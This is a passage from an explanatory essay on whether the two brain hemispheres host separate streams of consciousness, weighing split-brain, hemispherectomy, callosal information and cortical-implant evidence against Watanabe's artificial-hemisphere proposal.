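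Bayne also thinks that if patients had the two streams Sperry describes, those streams would be more separate than the evidence suggests. Most patients can still compare the relative size and motion of things in the two half-fields, though not their shape or colour. One patient, N.G., could match a pattern in her left hand to one in her right half-field, but not a pattern in her right hand to one in her left half-field. Some philosophers respond that the two streams may partly overlap.

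If the switch model is right, it's odd that patients so rarely notice their experience changing. Bayne suggests that the left hemisphere may be the conscious one most of the time outside the laboratory, and that the surgery may damage patients' ability to notice a switch.

Koch describes a patient who is harder for Bayne to explain. The neurologist Victor Mark filmed an interview in which he asked her how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand raised two fingers, and her left hand reached over and pushed them down. After several more attempts, she raised three fingers on her right hand and one on her left at the same time. Two streams would explain this easily. Bayne would have to say that one of the two answers did not come from conscious experience.

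Lövgren raises a similar difficulty about the key-ring trial. The patient can use each word in purposeful action or speech, which normally justifies saying that a person is conscious of it, but she cannot use the two together. Lövgren thinks the best explanation is that she experiences both words, but not in a single experience. To deny this, a defender of the switch model must say either that one word guided a deliberate response without being experienced, or that she experienced the words one after the other.

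Successive experiences fit the trial fairly well, because the patient speaks first and searches afterwards. Lövgren replies that experiences separated by a very short time can still be disunified. This may refute Bayne's claim that the patient's consciousness stays unified, but it does not defend the constraint, because Watanabe needs both hemispheres to host experience at once. Two experiences in quick succession could belong to a single stream that moved between hemispheres.

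Bayne suspects that switching also happens in intact brains. When A. D. Milner and J. J. Dunne showed ordinary people mismatched half-faces for a tenth of a second, with a white strip over the join, the viewers had great difficulty noticing the mismatch. When they missed it, they reported one complete face. As in Levy's patients, spoken answers favoured the right half-field, and answers given with the left hand favoured the left. If the viewers' experience was switching between hemispheres, then experiencing a whole scene does not require both hemispheres to host experience at the same time. But a very brief picture with a hidden join is far from ordinary vision, so it would be rash to conclude that someone looking around a room experiences only half of it at a time.

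### People with one working hemisphere

Patients with a single working hemisphere are easier to interpret, because that hemisphere has no partner to exchange information or alternate with. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing a whole hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or by cutting its connections to the rest of the brain but leaving it in the skull (hemispherotomy). Some of these patients go on to complete college and hold regular jobs, as Blackmon notes, and they are conscious by any ordinary standard.

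The Wada test has a similar effect for a few minutes. Doctors inject a barbiturate into the carotid artery on one side of the neck to anaesthetise the hemisphere on that side, and the patient performs language and memory tasks with the other. Once the drug wears off, they repeat the procedure on the other side. Doctors use the test to plan surgery, and all four patients in Bekir's study had taken it to establish which hemisphere handled language.

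The Wada test is weaker evidence about vision than about language. The drug usually reaches only the areas supplied by two of the hemisphere's three main arteries. The third, the posterior cerebral artery, supplies most of the visual cortex, so the part of the brain that matters most to Watanabe may remain active on both sides.

Together, these patients give good evidence that either hemisphere can support a stream without the other. They don't show that each hemisphere has its own stream in an intact brain, where the two might jointly support a single stream.

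### Cortex with no way in or out

After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere can stay alive in the skull. It receives almost nothing from the senses and controls no muscles, so no behaviour could reveal experience in it. Researchers have instead looked for signs of experience in its neural activity.

In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people who had had the operation and 24 healthy volunteers. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream, remember or think about the future. Many researchers think this network is necessary for consciousness, and damage to it accompanies disorders of consciousness.

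Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had little enough damage to analyse. As a group, they retained the network's usual positive correlations but had no significant link to the connected hemisphere. In healthy brains, activity in the network also tends to fall when activity in certain other regions rises, and this opposing pattern was significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues infer that these hemispheres, if conscious at all, may have a lower level of consciousness than in ordinary waking life. Because the network may be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, they do not claim that its presence proves consciousness.

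Electrical activity gives more reason for doubt. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, found sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex while the patients were awake. Slow waves are typical of deep sleep, when people usually report little or no experience. In an earlier study of the same operation, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) also concluded that the isolated hemisphere has a lower level of consciousness. These findings don't contradict Bauer, because a hemisphere can meet a necessary condition for experience and still experience nothing.

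These hemispheres were damaged before the surgery, so their condition may not show what healthy cortex would do in isolation. It still casts doubt on the idea that a living hemisphere automatically keeps a stream when surgeons disconnect it. The hemispheres in Sperry's patients were disconnected from each other but still connected to the brain stem and the body.

### Did the surviving mind exist before the operation?

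Blackmon thinks hemispherectomy reveals something about the brain before surgery. Split-brain evidence does not establish that each hemisphere already hosts a stream while connected to the other, but Blackmon's argument could give Watanabe that premise.

Blackmon starts from patients who experience the loss of a hemisphere. To experience a loss, he argues, one must first experience having the thing and then being without it, even if the moment of loss goes unnoticed. When a hemispherectomy removes the right hemisphere, the whole brain cannot be what loses it, because the right hemisphere is part of the whole brain and does not interact with itself. The left hemisphere interacts with the right and later goes on without it, so he concludes that the left hemisphere (or some part of it) was already having experiences before the operation. The same argument applies to the right hemisphere when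 surgeons remove the left, and to both in a Wada test. Blackmon therefore holds that an ordinary person has at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole brain.

The argument rests on Blackmon's assumption that a thing's experiences depend only on its own internal physical properties. If it is true, a hemisphere could not gain or lose a mind merely because of what lies next to it. Many philosophers accept the assumption, though Blackmon acknowledges that it is controversial.

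One can reply that the operation creates the separate stream. When a bar magnet is sawn in half, each half has a north and a south pole, although the original bar had no pole in the middle. Similarly, the intact brain might host one stream, which continues in a smaller form after the loss of a hemisphere. The patient remembers the time with two working hemispheres because the whole brain had those experiences and the surviving half retains traces of them. On this account, the person experienced both the earlier and the later state and lost a part of the brain in between, as someone might lose a leg.

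Blackmon could answer that the surviving hemisphere changes too little at the moment of the cut to acquire a mind. It would be strange if a hemisphere became conscious just by losing signals, and in a Wada test the separate mind would have to appear as the drug took effect and vanish a few minutes later. But these consequences are less strange if a single stream shrinks and then expands again, because no new mind has to appear. The surviving hemisphere also changes physically, since its activity alters when the other stops sending signals.

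*An information integration theory of consciousness* offers one precise version of the reply, in which whether a hemisphere hosts a stream depends partly on its connections. Blackmon's assumption rules this out, so his argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already accept that a connected hemisphere can be conscious separately from the whole.

Blackmon's argument also implies more minds than Watanabe wants. People lose single neurons all the time and remain conscious, so there should also be a mind for the whole brain minus one neuron, another for the brain minus a different neuron, and so on into the billions. Blackmon accepts this and says that we already didn't know how much brain is enough for a mind, so the large number introduces no new mystery. But Watanabe's contrast between two streams and one would lose most of its meaning in a brain with billions of overlapping minds.

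A more serious problem for Watanabe is that the argument doesn't establish what each hemisphere experiences. Blackmon says that patients in a Wada test can report what they can no longer see, and he takes such deficits as evidence of what the waking hemisphere was used to. Suppose the left hemisphere had its own experiences before the test and was used to seeing the cup on the left as well as everything on the right. It would then have been seeing the whole room with the help of signals from the right hemisphere. The constraint is supposed to rule this out. Even if Blackmon's argument succeeds completely, Watanabe still needs to show that the left hemisphere's earlier experience covered only the right half-field.

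### What the hemispheres still share

Callosotomy separates the two sheets of cortex, but both remain attached to the same lower parts of the brain, including the brain stem and the thalamus, a pair of linked structures near the centre of the brain. The brain stem releases chemicals that keep the cortex awake, and the thalamus exchanges signals with almost all of the cortex. Koch notes that damage no bigger than a sugar cube on both sides of one part of the thalamus can end consciousness, probably permanently, whereas people can lose large areas of cortex and stay conscious.

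Sleep is a clear example of this sharing. Dolphins can sleep with one hemisphere at a time, but split-brain patients do not start to do so after surgery, even though electrical recordings in *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* show that fewer slow waves cross between their hemispheres. Emotional arousal also seems to affect both hemispheres, probably because they receive common input from lower in the brain.

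These lower structures do not seem able to replace the corpus callosum as a route for detailed information. All four of Bekir's patients had intact pathways below the cortex, but only BT combined information normally. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the callosal connections from simulations of healthy brains, the remaining connections below the cortex could not sustain widespread networks across the hemispheres. So the lower structures may do little to carry a picture of the cup between the hemispheres but still be essential for experiencing it.

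Bayne thinks the systems below the cortex are essential. In his view, the cortex probably doesn't generate consciousness by itself and contributes to its contents only when it works with those systems. He uses this to explain how one stream could move between hemispheres without a break. Blackmon considers a stronger view, that the brain stem is conscious and the hemispheres are not. He rejects it for lack of evidence, since it would make all the planning and self-control that depend on the frontal cortex unconscious. Bayne's weaker claim does not have this consequence, because the hemispheres could still be part of what is conscious.

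An artificial hemisphere might have no such support, because the fibres that Watanabe's laboratory plans to connect to it do not carry the brain stem's chemicals to the cortex. Engineers could simulate a brain stem and thalamus inside the machine, but the subject would then have two separate systems for staying awake and might fall asleep while the machine's half remained active. Split-brain patients tell us little about such a pair, because both of their hemispheres depend on the same system. If Bayne is right, a machine without these simulated structures could at most supply the left half of a scene to a stream that the subject's own brain stem and thalamus sustain.

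## How much information passes between the hemispheres

In 2014 Watanabe thought that each hemisphere hosts its own half of the scene. He based this partly on split-brain patients and partly on his view that the fibres between the hemispheres carry too little information for either hemisphere to see the whole scene by itself.

### What the fibres connect

Koch says the corpus callosum contains about 200 million axons, the long fibres through which neurons send signals. Each runs from a neuron in one hemisphere to the other hemisphere. He counts 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, so only about one in 80 can have an axon that crosses. The right hemisphere therefore can't send the left a copy of everything its neurons are doing.

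The left hemisphere might not need a full copy, though. Everything a person sees enters the brain through two optic nerves with about a million fibres each, and each hemisphere gets roughly half of the total. If only 1 per cent of callosal fibres served vision, and half of those ran each way, the left hemisphere would receive about as many visual fibres from the right hemisphere as the right hemisphere receives from the eyes. So the number of fibres doesn't settle whether the left hemisphere could get a detailed picture of the cup, because that also depends on which cells the fibres come from.

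Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1. Each V1 cell responds to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle, in a small patch of the visual field. Callosal fibres at this stage mainly join cells whose patches lie along the vertical midline, where the two half-fields meet. These fibres can help the brain connect the two parts of a table edge that crosses the midline. But if the cup is well to the left of the mark, the V1 cells that respond to its pattern have few direct links to the left hemisphere.

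Later visual areas, such as those on the underside of the temporal lobe, have links between the hemispheres that cover much more of the scene, and many of their cells respond to objects on either side of the midline. These cells also show the stimulus-invariance that Watanabe relies on, which helps the brain recognise a cup wherever it is and however large it looks. But the activity of such a cell reveals little about which cup is there.

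### From missing detail to a second stream

Watanabe compressed his argument into a few sentences of the Berkeley abstract. Applied to an intact brain, it seems to go like this:

1. A person experiences fine detail on both sides of the mark.
2. The early visual areas process this detail but exchange little of it, except near the midline.
3. The later areas exchange signals about the whole scene, but their cells ignore much of the detail.
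4. The fine detail on the left therefore never reaches the left hemisphere, which cannot host the experience of it.
5. The right hemisphere processes that detail, so it must host the experience.

The weakest step is the inference that the fibres together don't carry a detail because single cells don't respond to it. Each of the eye's three types of cone cell responds to a broad range of wavelengths, and no single cone's response distinguishes a change of colour from a change of brightness. Yet people can distinguish a huge number of colours because the visual system compares the responses of the three types. Cells in the later visual areas might similarly preserve the pattern on a cup in their combined activity, even if each of them responds to many different cups. Even twenty cells that can only be on or off have more than a million possible combinations.

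Watanabe's argument therefore requires that the crossing fibres as a whole lose the detail. Neuroscientists could in principle test this by recording from many of the fibres at once and trying to work out which cup the person was looking at. Success would show that the detail crosses, but failure would be less informative because a better method of analysis might succeed with the same recordings.

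The argument also depends on how much detail people experience away from the midline. Vision is sharpest where a person is looking, which is on the midline by definition, and much coarser towards the edges. The midline, where the links between the early areas are concentrated, therefore runs through the sharpest part of the scene. A cup far to the left still looks like a patterned cup, but seeing it that way may take less information than Watanabe supposes.

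### Ten squares and three bits

The argument would be much stronger if experimenters knew exactly how much information crossed the link. Suppose the cup in the machine's half-field has a row of ten squares, each black or white. The experimenter chooses one of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns at random, so identifying it takes 10 bits, one for each square. Suppose also that engineers have limited the interface to 3 bits per trial, enough for eight different messages.

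The machine could use the 3 bits to transmit the colours of the first three squares. The biological hemisphere would then have to guess the other seven, and would get them all right in 1 of every 128 (2⁷) trials on average. No code can do better, because the hemisphere has one best answer for each of the eight possible messages and so can name at most eight of the 1,024 patterns correctly, or 1 in 128.

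In 1,000 trials, a biological hemisphere that relied on the link should therefore name about eight patterns correctly. If the subject named 900 correctly, luck could not explain the result. Almost 10 bits per trial must have reached whatever part of the subject was answering, either because the restriction had failed or because the information had taken another route.

The restriction would have to apply to the whole trial. If the cup stayed in view, the machine could send three more colours at every glance and finish all ten squares in four. The experimenters would have to flash the pattern briefly and allow only one message. They would also have to fix the moment it is sent, because its timing can carry information.

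They would also have to ask for the whole pattern. If they asked only about the seventh square, the biological hemisphere could pass the question to the machine, and the answer would need only a single bit. In the same way, a person with a very low-bandwidth link could answer a question about any part of a rich scene, much as someone can learn what is on any page in a library by phoning the librarian. Watanabe wrote that people see and report a unified scene "without the total interhemispheric exchange of conscious visual information". That may be true, but people report only the parts of a scene they attend to, and those parts could cross as they are needed.

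Watanabe's example of a task that should require more exchange is "perfect symmetry detection", in which the subject might have to say whether a second row of squares, on the right, exactly mirrors the row on the left. To be right every time, the biological hemisphere would need all 10 bits, because it couldn't distinguish between two left-hand patterns that produced the same message. But it could do well with far fewer. If the machine sent the colours of three squares, the hemisphere would recognise every true match and reject about seven-eighths of randomly chosen mismatches. With a different code, a single bit could encode whether the number of black squares was odd or even, which would expose any change to a single square. Only near-perfect performance against a wide range of mismatches would therefore show that more information crossed than the link can carry.

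### Who reports the missing detail?

A detailed spoken report from the subject would be poor evidence for Watanabe that the machine hosts a stream. If the link carries enough information for the biological hemisphere to name all ten squares, that hemisphere can name them whether or not the machine hosts a stream. If the link carries less, the biological hemisphere can't name them all, even if the machine sees every one.

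Ordinary speech shows that intact brains are in the first case for much of what people see. If a person's left hemisphere controls speech, any detail on the left that they can put into words has crossed to that hemisphere in some form. Suppose an experimenter flashes four random letters to the left of the mark and the person reads them aloud. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible strings, so almost 19 bits must have reached the left hemisphere in that trial. Nearly all of this information presumably crossed through the callosum, since Pinto's patients in *Split brain* could not even compare stimuli across the two half-fields.

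Watanabe could reply that the detail need not cross if the machine produces part of the report. The left hand of Sperry's patient picked out a key although she denied seeing the word. Similarly, the machine might draw the ten squares with the subject's left hand while the biological hemisphere said there was a patterned cup on the left. The subject would then have reported every detail without breaking any law of physics, because the machine had all 10 bits from the start.

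The machine would need extra engineering to control the left hand, because the University of Tokyo laboratory's planned interface would connect only to fibres between the hemispheres, and the right hemisphere normally controls that hand through fibres that run down towards the spinal cord. A more basic problem is that an unconscious machine could draw the squares equally well, as a camera connected to a printer does. The spoken part of the report would need only the few bits that crossed the link. The drawing would show that the machine processed the pattern, and the words would show that the biological hemisphere knew something was there, but neither would show that anybody saw the ten squares as part of a single scene.

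A task that made the two sides depend on each other would be better, but it would bring back the same dilemma. The subject might have to say whether the pattern on the left matched one on the right, which neither side could do alone. One side would then have to receive information about the other's pattern.

Watanabe might say that the subject's own experience matters more than the report, since he plans for researchers to see for themselves. The joined subject might see ten squares on the left as vividly as anything on the right, but the biological hemisphere would still have only 3 bits about them. It could report that the squares looked sharp, which takes one bit, but not which ones were black. If surgeons later disconnected the machine, the biological hemisphere wouldn't remember the full pattern either. Watanabe would have evidence of a detailed experience only while he was part machine,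 and he couldn't tell anyone the details through his own speech.

### Chaos in place of information

In Berkeley, Watanabe proposed a more radical solution. He suggested that the chaotic fluctuation he identified with consciousness, which he distinguished from ordinary information, crosses between the hemispheres.

In Watanabe's account, a change in what the person sees begins by altering the average activity of some group of neurons. The altered activity disturbs the fluctuation nearby, and the disturbance spreads as a wave through the whole system, including the other hemisphere. He describes this as the content being "read" into consciousness.

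Small differences grow in a chaotic system. One such system doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeats. After ten doublings, 0.1 becomes 0.4 and 0.1001 becomes 0.5024, so the gap between them has grown about a thousandfold. But someone who sees only the final 0.5024 cannot work out the starting number, because 1,024 different starting numbers lead to it.

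Watanabe needs both properties. The growing gap lets a detail on the left affect the whole brain, and the difficulty of working backwards lets him say that the left hemisphere has not received the detail as information "in the normal sense". He says that tracing a fluctuation back to its cause would require knowing the initial state of every neuron with infinite precision. He still thinks the fluctuation lets the hemispheres solve tasks such as symmetry detection without exchanging the Shannon information these tasks would otherwise require.

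Shannon information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A signal can carry it even if an outside observer can't decode the signal, just as a recipient with the key can read an encrypted letter that a thief can't. If the left hemisphere uses the fluctuation to name the pattern on the left correctly, the fluctuation has reduced that hemisphere's uncertainty about the pattern and so has carried Shannon information. If the left hemisphere can't extract anything about the pattern from the fluctuation, the fluctuation can't help it give the right answer. The relevant theorem is the data-processing inequality, which states that no processing of a signal can increase the information it carries about its source.

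In the example of the ten squares, the fluctuation would have to supply the 7 bits that the restricted link leaves out. Either it does, and the link's true capacity is 10 bits, or it doesn't, and the subject still fails 127 times out of 128. Chaos doesn't create a third possibility. Deterministic chaos, which occurs in the weather and in some pendulums, obeys the ordinary laws of physics.

Watanabe openly admitted the conflict with physics and attributed it to a "metaphysical assumption" that chaotic fluctuation is consciousness. But identifying a physical process with consciousness does not change what the process can transmit. To change that, consciousness would have to affect neurons in a way that their physical activity does not, and a theory that implies this would need extraordinary evidence. Watanabe cited brain scans as support, some with simultaneous electrical recordings, that he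 thought showed large-scale fluctuations with causal effects. Such fluctuations could exist without being conscious or breaking any physical law. The animal experiment in which a filter would remove these fluctuations was supposed to provide stronger evidence.

### What the 2011 study measured

Watanabe also brought to Berkeley his own evidence that human V1 does not respond to changes in awareness. In *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1*, Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues (2011) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They wanted to separate seeing an object from paying attention to it, which usually happen together.

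Sterzer, Stein and colleagues (2014) describe the design in *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression*. Participants looked at a disc of moving stripes while other patterns flashed, mostly around it. They could see the disc when it was shown to the same eye as the flashing patterns, but the patterns suppressed it from awareness when they were shown to the other eye. In half of the conditions, participants attended to the disc and reported whether it was visible. In the other half, they did a demanding letter task at the centre of the screen. Attending to the disc clearly raised the response in V1, but the disc's visibility had only a small, statistically insignificant effect.

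The Max Planck Society's *Attention and awareness uncoupled* presented this as the first experimental evidence that attention modulates V1 and awareness does not. That is too strong, because the published data came from only four people, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. According to Sterzer and colleagues, each person did only six to nine runs, with one 16-second trial of each condition per run. Participants may also have called the disc invisible when they could still see it faintly. In 2013 another team used a very similar design with much greater statistical power and found that V1 responded more strongly when the disc was visible. This effect was small compared with the effect of attention in Watanabe's study and the effect of awareness in later visual areas.

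Recordings from monkeys also suggest a small effect. Sterzer and colleagues note that only about 20 per cent of the neurons recorded in V1 and its neighbour V2 changed their firing with what the animal perceived. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) found in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* that V1 activity changed slightly but significantly during suppression. It also changed in anaesthetised monkeys, so at least some of the change does not seem to require awareness. *Contextual Modulation of Feedforward Inputs to Primary Visual Cortex* (2022) cites an experiment by Maier and colleagues in which scans and electrical recordings of V1 diverged widely during the same suppression procedure.

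*Ongoing Slow Fluctuations in V1 Impact on Visual Perception* (2016) found that V1 on the same side as the target, which is not the side that processes the target first, had a higher peak response when participants consciously saw the target. Something associated with seeing the target seems to have affected both hemispheres. It could have been a general signal with no detail about the target, so the result fits Watanabe's argument and his critics' equally well.

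In 2011, Watanabe told RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, that he did not think the "Battle of V1" was fully settled. His result probably holds in the weaker form that awareness affects V1 much less than attention does.

Neither version shows how much information crosses the callosum, because the experiment compared activity within V1 and did not measure traffic between the hemispheres. Watanabe may have wanted the experiment to show that consciousness depends on later areas, where cells are more invariant, in which case the hemispheres' conscious areas would exchange only coarse signals. But if V1 does not host experience, people can experience fine detail only if it survives into the later areas, which have extensive links across the callosum. He would therefore have to show that the detail survives within each hemisphere's later areas but is missing from the fibres that cross between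 the hemispheres. This is possible, since the cells that send fibres across may be unusually invariant, but the 2011 study provides no evidence for it.

### Later versions of the argument

Watanabe's later summaries keep the conclusion of the information argument but omit the reasoning behind it. The 2020 OIST abstract's master-master assumption is roughly what the Berkeley assumption, about connections and invariance, was supposed to help prove. The abstract does not mention stimulus-invariance, chaotic fluctuation or any conflict with physics.

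Watanabe's candidate for consciousness has also changed. His 2022 book has a chapter titled "Is Consciousness Information or Algorithm?", and according to the publisher's overview, the book's answer is a neural algorithm. An algorithm is a procedure, so two brains could follow the same one even if their fluctuations differed. Watanabe told Research Features that he still wants the simulated network to have the "complex noise" of a mammal's brain, and in his 2024 paper he proposed training a network to reproduce the neural dynamics in which consciousness probably resides. Neither statement requires the noise to be consciousness itself or to carry anything between hemispheres that can't be measured with Shannon's theory.

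The publications list of his University of Tokyo laboratory suggests the same. It includes a 2021 essay on free will whose title refers to quantum fluctuations, but no title on the chaotic fluctuation hypothesis. Two conference papers from 2025 describe networks based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. One trains the network as an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and rebuild it. This approach is closer to his generative model than to the chaotic fluctuation hypothesis.

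He has held more firmly to his view of V1. The 2020 OIST abstract cites the 2011 study and lists a paper, then "in revision", whose title states that V1 in mice is not part of the circuitry critical for visual perception. The laboratory's list, which runs to 2026, still describes the paper as "in revision". A 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* reports that brightness illusions drive a response in V1 under the influence of higher areas, so V1 activity can follow how bright something appears as well as the light that reaches the eye.

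Watanabe's position is more plausible without the conflict with physics, but he also loses his explanation of how a subject could report detail that never crossed the link. He then has to accept that any report the biological hemisphere produces about the machine's half of the scene depends on information that hemisphere has received.

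## Whether the biological hemisphere could be doing all the seeing

Even if the subject sees the whole room, including the cup to the left of the mark, all the experience might be in the biological hemisphere, with the machine acting only as an elaborate camera. Blind people with implants in the visual cortex already have something like this primary-secondary arrangement.

### Points of light from a camera

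These implants bypass the eyes and optic nerves. A surgeon places electrodes in the visual cortex, and a computer selects which ones to activate, often from a camera image. Current through one electrode makes nearby neurons fire, and the person sees a small flash of light, called a phosphene. *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex produces form vision* (2020) explains that the visual cortex forms a map of the visual field, so each electrode adds a flash at one predictable place. Engineers try to build shapes out of these flashes.

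Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues describe a blind 57-year-old woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of the electrodes produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart produced separate ones. After training, she could recognise letters such as L and O.

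A team led from the Illinois Institute of Technology has used more electrodes. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports that its first participant received 400 and its second 512. Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant Advances the Frontier* (2026) announced a third operation, with 544 electrodes, and said that the device helps participants navigate and perform basic visual tasks. Even if every electrode produced a separate flash, 544 flashes would not fill a 24-by-24 grid. Neuralink has not yet implanted its rival device, Blindsight, in a person, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. According to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses*, phosphenes alone remain far from natural vision.

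The flashes appear when neurons in the person's own cortex fire, and what the person sees depends on how those neurons respond, so nobody concludes that the camera or the computer sees. The Australian eye-care site Eyesmart describes an experiment in which recorded brain activity predicted a participant's perceptions better than the stimulation settings did. The flashes also don't combine into a picture as pixels would, because the electrodes interact.

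An artificial hemisphere would take over much more of the brain's processing than these devices do. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) treats the percepts from implants as a rudimentary case of offloading this processing to a machine, and predicts that more important parts of it will follow. A machine that did everything a right hemisphere does would do far more than a camera, so comparing it to one can't show that it would experience nothing.

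The biological hemisphere would also have a harder task than the brain of Fernández's patient did. Her electrodes were in her right visual cortex, which maps the left half-field in a normal brain. Watanabe's subject would have no right visual cortex, so for the camera explanation to work, the left hemisphere would have to see the left half of the room, which according to the constraint it has never done.

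### A girl born with one hemisphere

At least one person's left hemisphere sees both halves of the visual field. *Bilateral visual field maps in a patient with only one hemisphere* (Modha, 2009) reproduces the abstract of Lars Muckli, Marcus Naumer and Wolf Singer's brain-imaging study of a girl whose right hemisphere had stopped developing before the seventh week of gestation. Medical Xpress' *Scientists reveal secret of girl with 'all seeing eye'* (2009) adds that she was ten, lived in Germany, went to an ordinary school and could roller-skate. Doctors discovered the missing hemisphere only when she was three, after she had seizures. She had almost perfect vision of both half-fields through one eye.

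Fibres from the half of each retina nearer the nose normally cross to the opposite hemisphere. In the left eye, these fibres carry the left half-field. The girl had no right hemisphere to attract them, so they grew into the left side of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1. Her V1 contained a continuous map of each half-field, and the two maps overlapped. In parts of V2 and V3, small patches were devoted to the left half-field.

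*Bilateral population receptive fields in congenital hemihydranencephaly* (Fracasso, Koenraads and colleagues) describes another patient, who had lost nearly all of the right cortex before birth and whose vision also extended well into both halves of the visual field.

So one human hemisphere can support sight of a whole scene, and any version of the constraint that denies this is false. Watanabe can narrow his claim to a hemisphere that developed alongside the other one and lost it in adulthood. The girl's hemisphere also received the left half-field directly from her eye, whereas his subject's would receive it only through the interface.

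### Losing a hemisphere after birth

Age at the time of the loss seems to matter a great deal. One child who lost a hemisphere at four months later developed a normal visual field. In *Stimulus- and Neural-Referred Visual Receptive Field Properties following Hemispherectomy*, Halbertsma, Haak and Cornelissen (2019) studied a 16-year-old girl whose left hemisphere had been removed when she was three. She had partly recovered her movement and spoke two languages, but she was still completely blind in the right half-field.

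They scanned her while she watched a checkerboard bar drift across a screen. For each small piece of her V1, they compared a model in which it responded to a single patch of the visual field with one in which it responded to two mirror-image patches. The two-patch model did not fit better, as it would have if her V1 had acquired a map of the missing side.

Halbertsma and her colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how fibres grow. In a fetus with one hemisphere, fibres that would have crossed to the missing hemisphere stay on their own side. In a child operated on at age three, the fibres have already crossed when the surgeon cuts them, and the chemical gradients that guided their growth are gone.

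Older patients fit the same pattern. *The Role of Population Receptive Field Sizes in Higher-Order Visual Dysfunction* describes someone who had a right hemispherectomy at 17 and whose left hemisphere kept mostly normal maps. Adults with damage to the visual pathways on one side usually become blind in the opposite half-field of both eyes. Chokron, Perez and Peyrin (2016) report in *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* that activity in the visual cortex reorganises after a stroke, in ways that seem to depend on which side was damaged. This reorganisation is a much smaller change than acquiring a second map.

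This seems to help Watanabe's case, since he would be working with adults. But after a hemispherectomy, nothing supplies the remaining hemisphere with a detailed picture of the missing half of the visual field, so it has little to build a map from. An artificial hemisphere might supply that picture all day for years. Nobody knows how an adult hemisphere would respond, because no adult has been in that position.

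### Cells that already respond to both sides

The camera explanation may not require any reorganisation. In *The representation of the ipsilateral visual field in human cerebral cortex*, Tootell, Mendola and colleagues (1998) presented moving patterns in one half of people's visual field and used functional MRI to look for activity in the hemisphere on the same side. In early visual areas, they found activity only along the strip that represents the vertical midline, but in what were probably higher areas, it covered two large regions.

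Recordings from single neurons are consistent with this. *Single-cell selectivity and functional architecture of human lateral occipital complex* describes an experiment on a later visual area that responds to the shapes of objects. The experimenters showed a shape at 25 positions on a screen. Of the 46 cells that responded, 24 responded most strongly when the shape was in the opposite half-field, 13 when it was in the half-field on their own side, and nine when it was on the midline. *Differences in neural responses to ipsilateral stimuli in wide-view fields* reports that areas that respond to faces also respond to pictures on their own side that are 16 or even 32 degrees from the point of fixation.

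Much of this response probably depends on the other hemisphere. In the girl who lost her left hemisphere at three, cells in the lateral occipital cortex responded to unusually small parts of the scene, as one would expect if they had lost their input from the other side. A working interface might restore that input. Cells in an ordinary left hemisphere would then respond to the cup on the left from the day of the operation, as they did before it.

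Watanabe can't easily dismiss these cells, because his view that awareness does not affect V1 makes the later areas a more likely location for experience. Still, the cells' responses don't establish that experience occurs there, and they may lose much of the fine pattern on the cup.

### Would copying the natural traffic help?

Watanabe can reply that his interface would only copy the signals that naturally cross the corpus callosum. A cortical implant, by contrast, writes an image into tissue that the brain already uses for seeing, so we should expect the brain to see it. The University of Tokyo laboratory also cites a 2009 paper by Histed, Bonin and Reid for "critical problems" with writing information through electrodes in the grey matter, where the cell bodies are.

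The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because natural callosal signals also write activity into cortex. *Reorganization of Visual Callosal Connections Following Alterations of Retinal Input* describes animal experiments in which researchers cut the optic chiasm, where fibres from the eyes cross over. Each eye could then send signals only to the hemisphere on its own side, so a neuron could receive signals from the other eye only through the callosum. Neurons at the border between V1 and V2 responded to almost exactly the same spot in the scene through either route. *The Visual Callosal Connection* adds that these neurons also responded best to matching edge angles through the two routes. Near the midline, callosal fibres therefore do roughly what an implant's designers would like their electrodes to do. They do much less of this elsewhere in the early visual areas, so the difference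 is one of degree.

Watanabe's best evidence may come from blindsight. Celeghin, Diano and colleagues (2017), in *Intact hemisphere and corpus callosum compensate for visuomotor functions*, studied a patient with damage to V1 who could react to things without seeing them. They concluded that the intact hemisphere and the callosum helped make this possible. So a healthy hemisphere can apparently receive information about the other half-field and help the patient act on it without the patient seeing anything there, as Watanabe would predict. But the signals came from a hemisphere with a damaged V1 and were probably much poorer than those an undamaged hemisphere would send, which might be enough for sight.

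A more basic weakness of the reply is that a perfect copy of the natural traffic would preserve whatever arrangement the brain had before. The copy wouldn't make the left hemisphere start seeing the cup on the left, but if the left hemisphere had been seeing the whole room all along with the right hemisphere's help, it would continue to. Copying the traffic therefore rules out the camera explanation only for someone who already accepts that the intact brain is primary-primary.

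### Controls against the camera explanation

Experimenters could narrow down the possibilities in several ways. The biological hemisphere might see the machine's half of the scene because it was always able to use such signals, or because it has reorganised since the operation. The table lists what the subject should report, or what a scan should show, in each case if the interface works and the experimenters use Watanabe's ordinary physics-respecting test.

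| Control | The machine hosts a stream | The biological hemisphere could always use such signals | The biological hemisphere has reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the machine off | Left half disappears | Left half disappears | Left half disappears |
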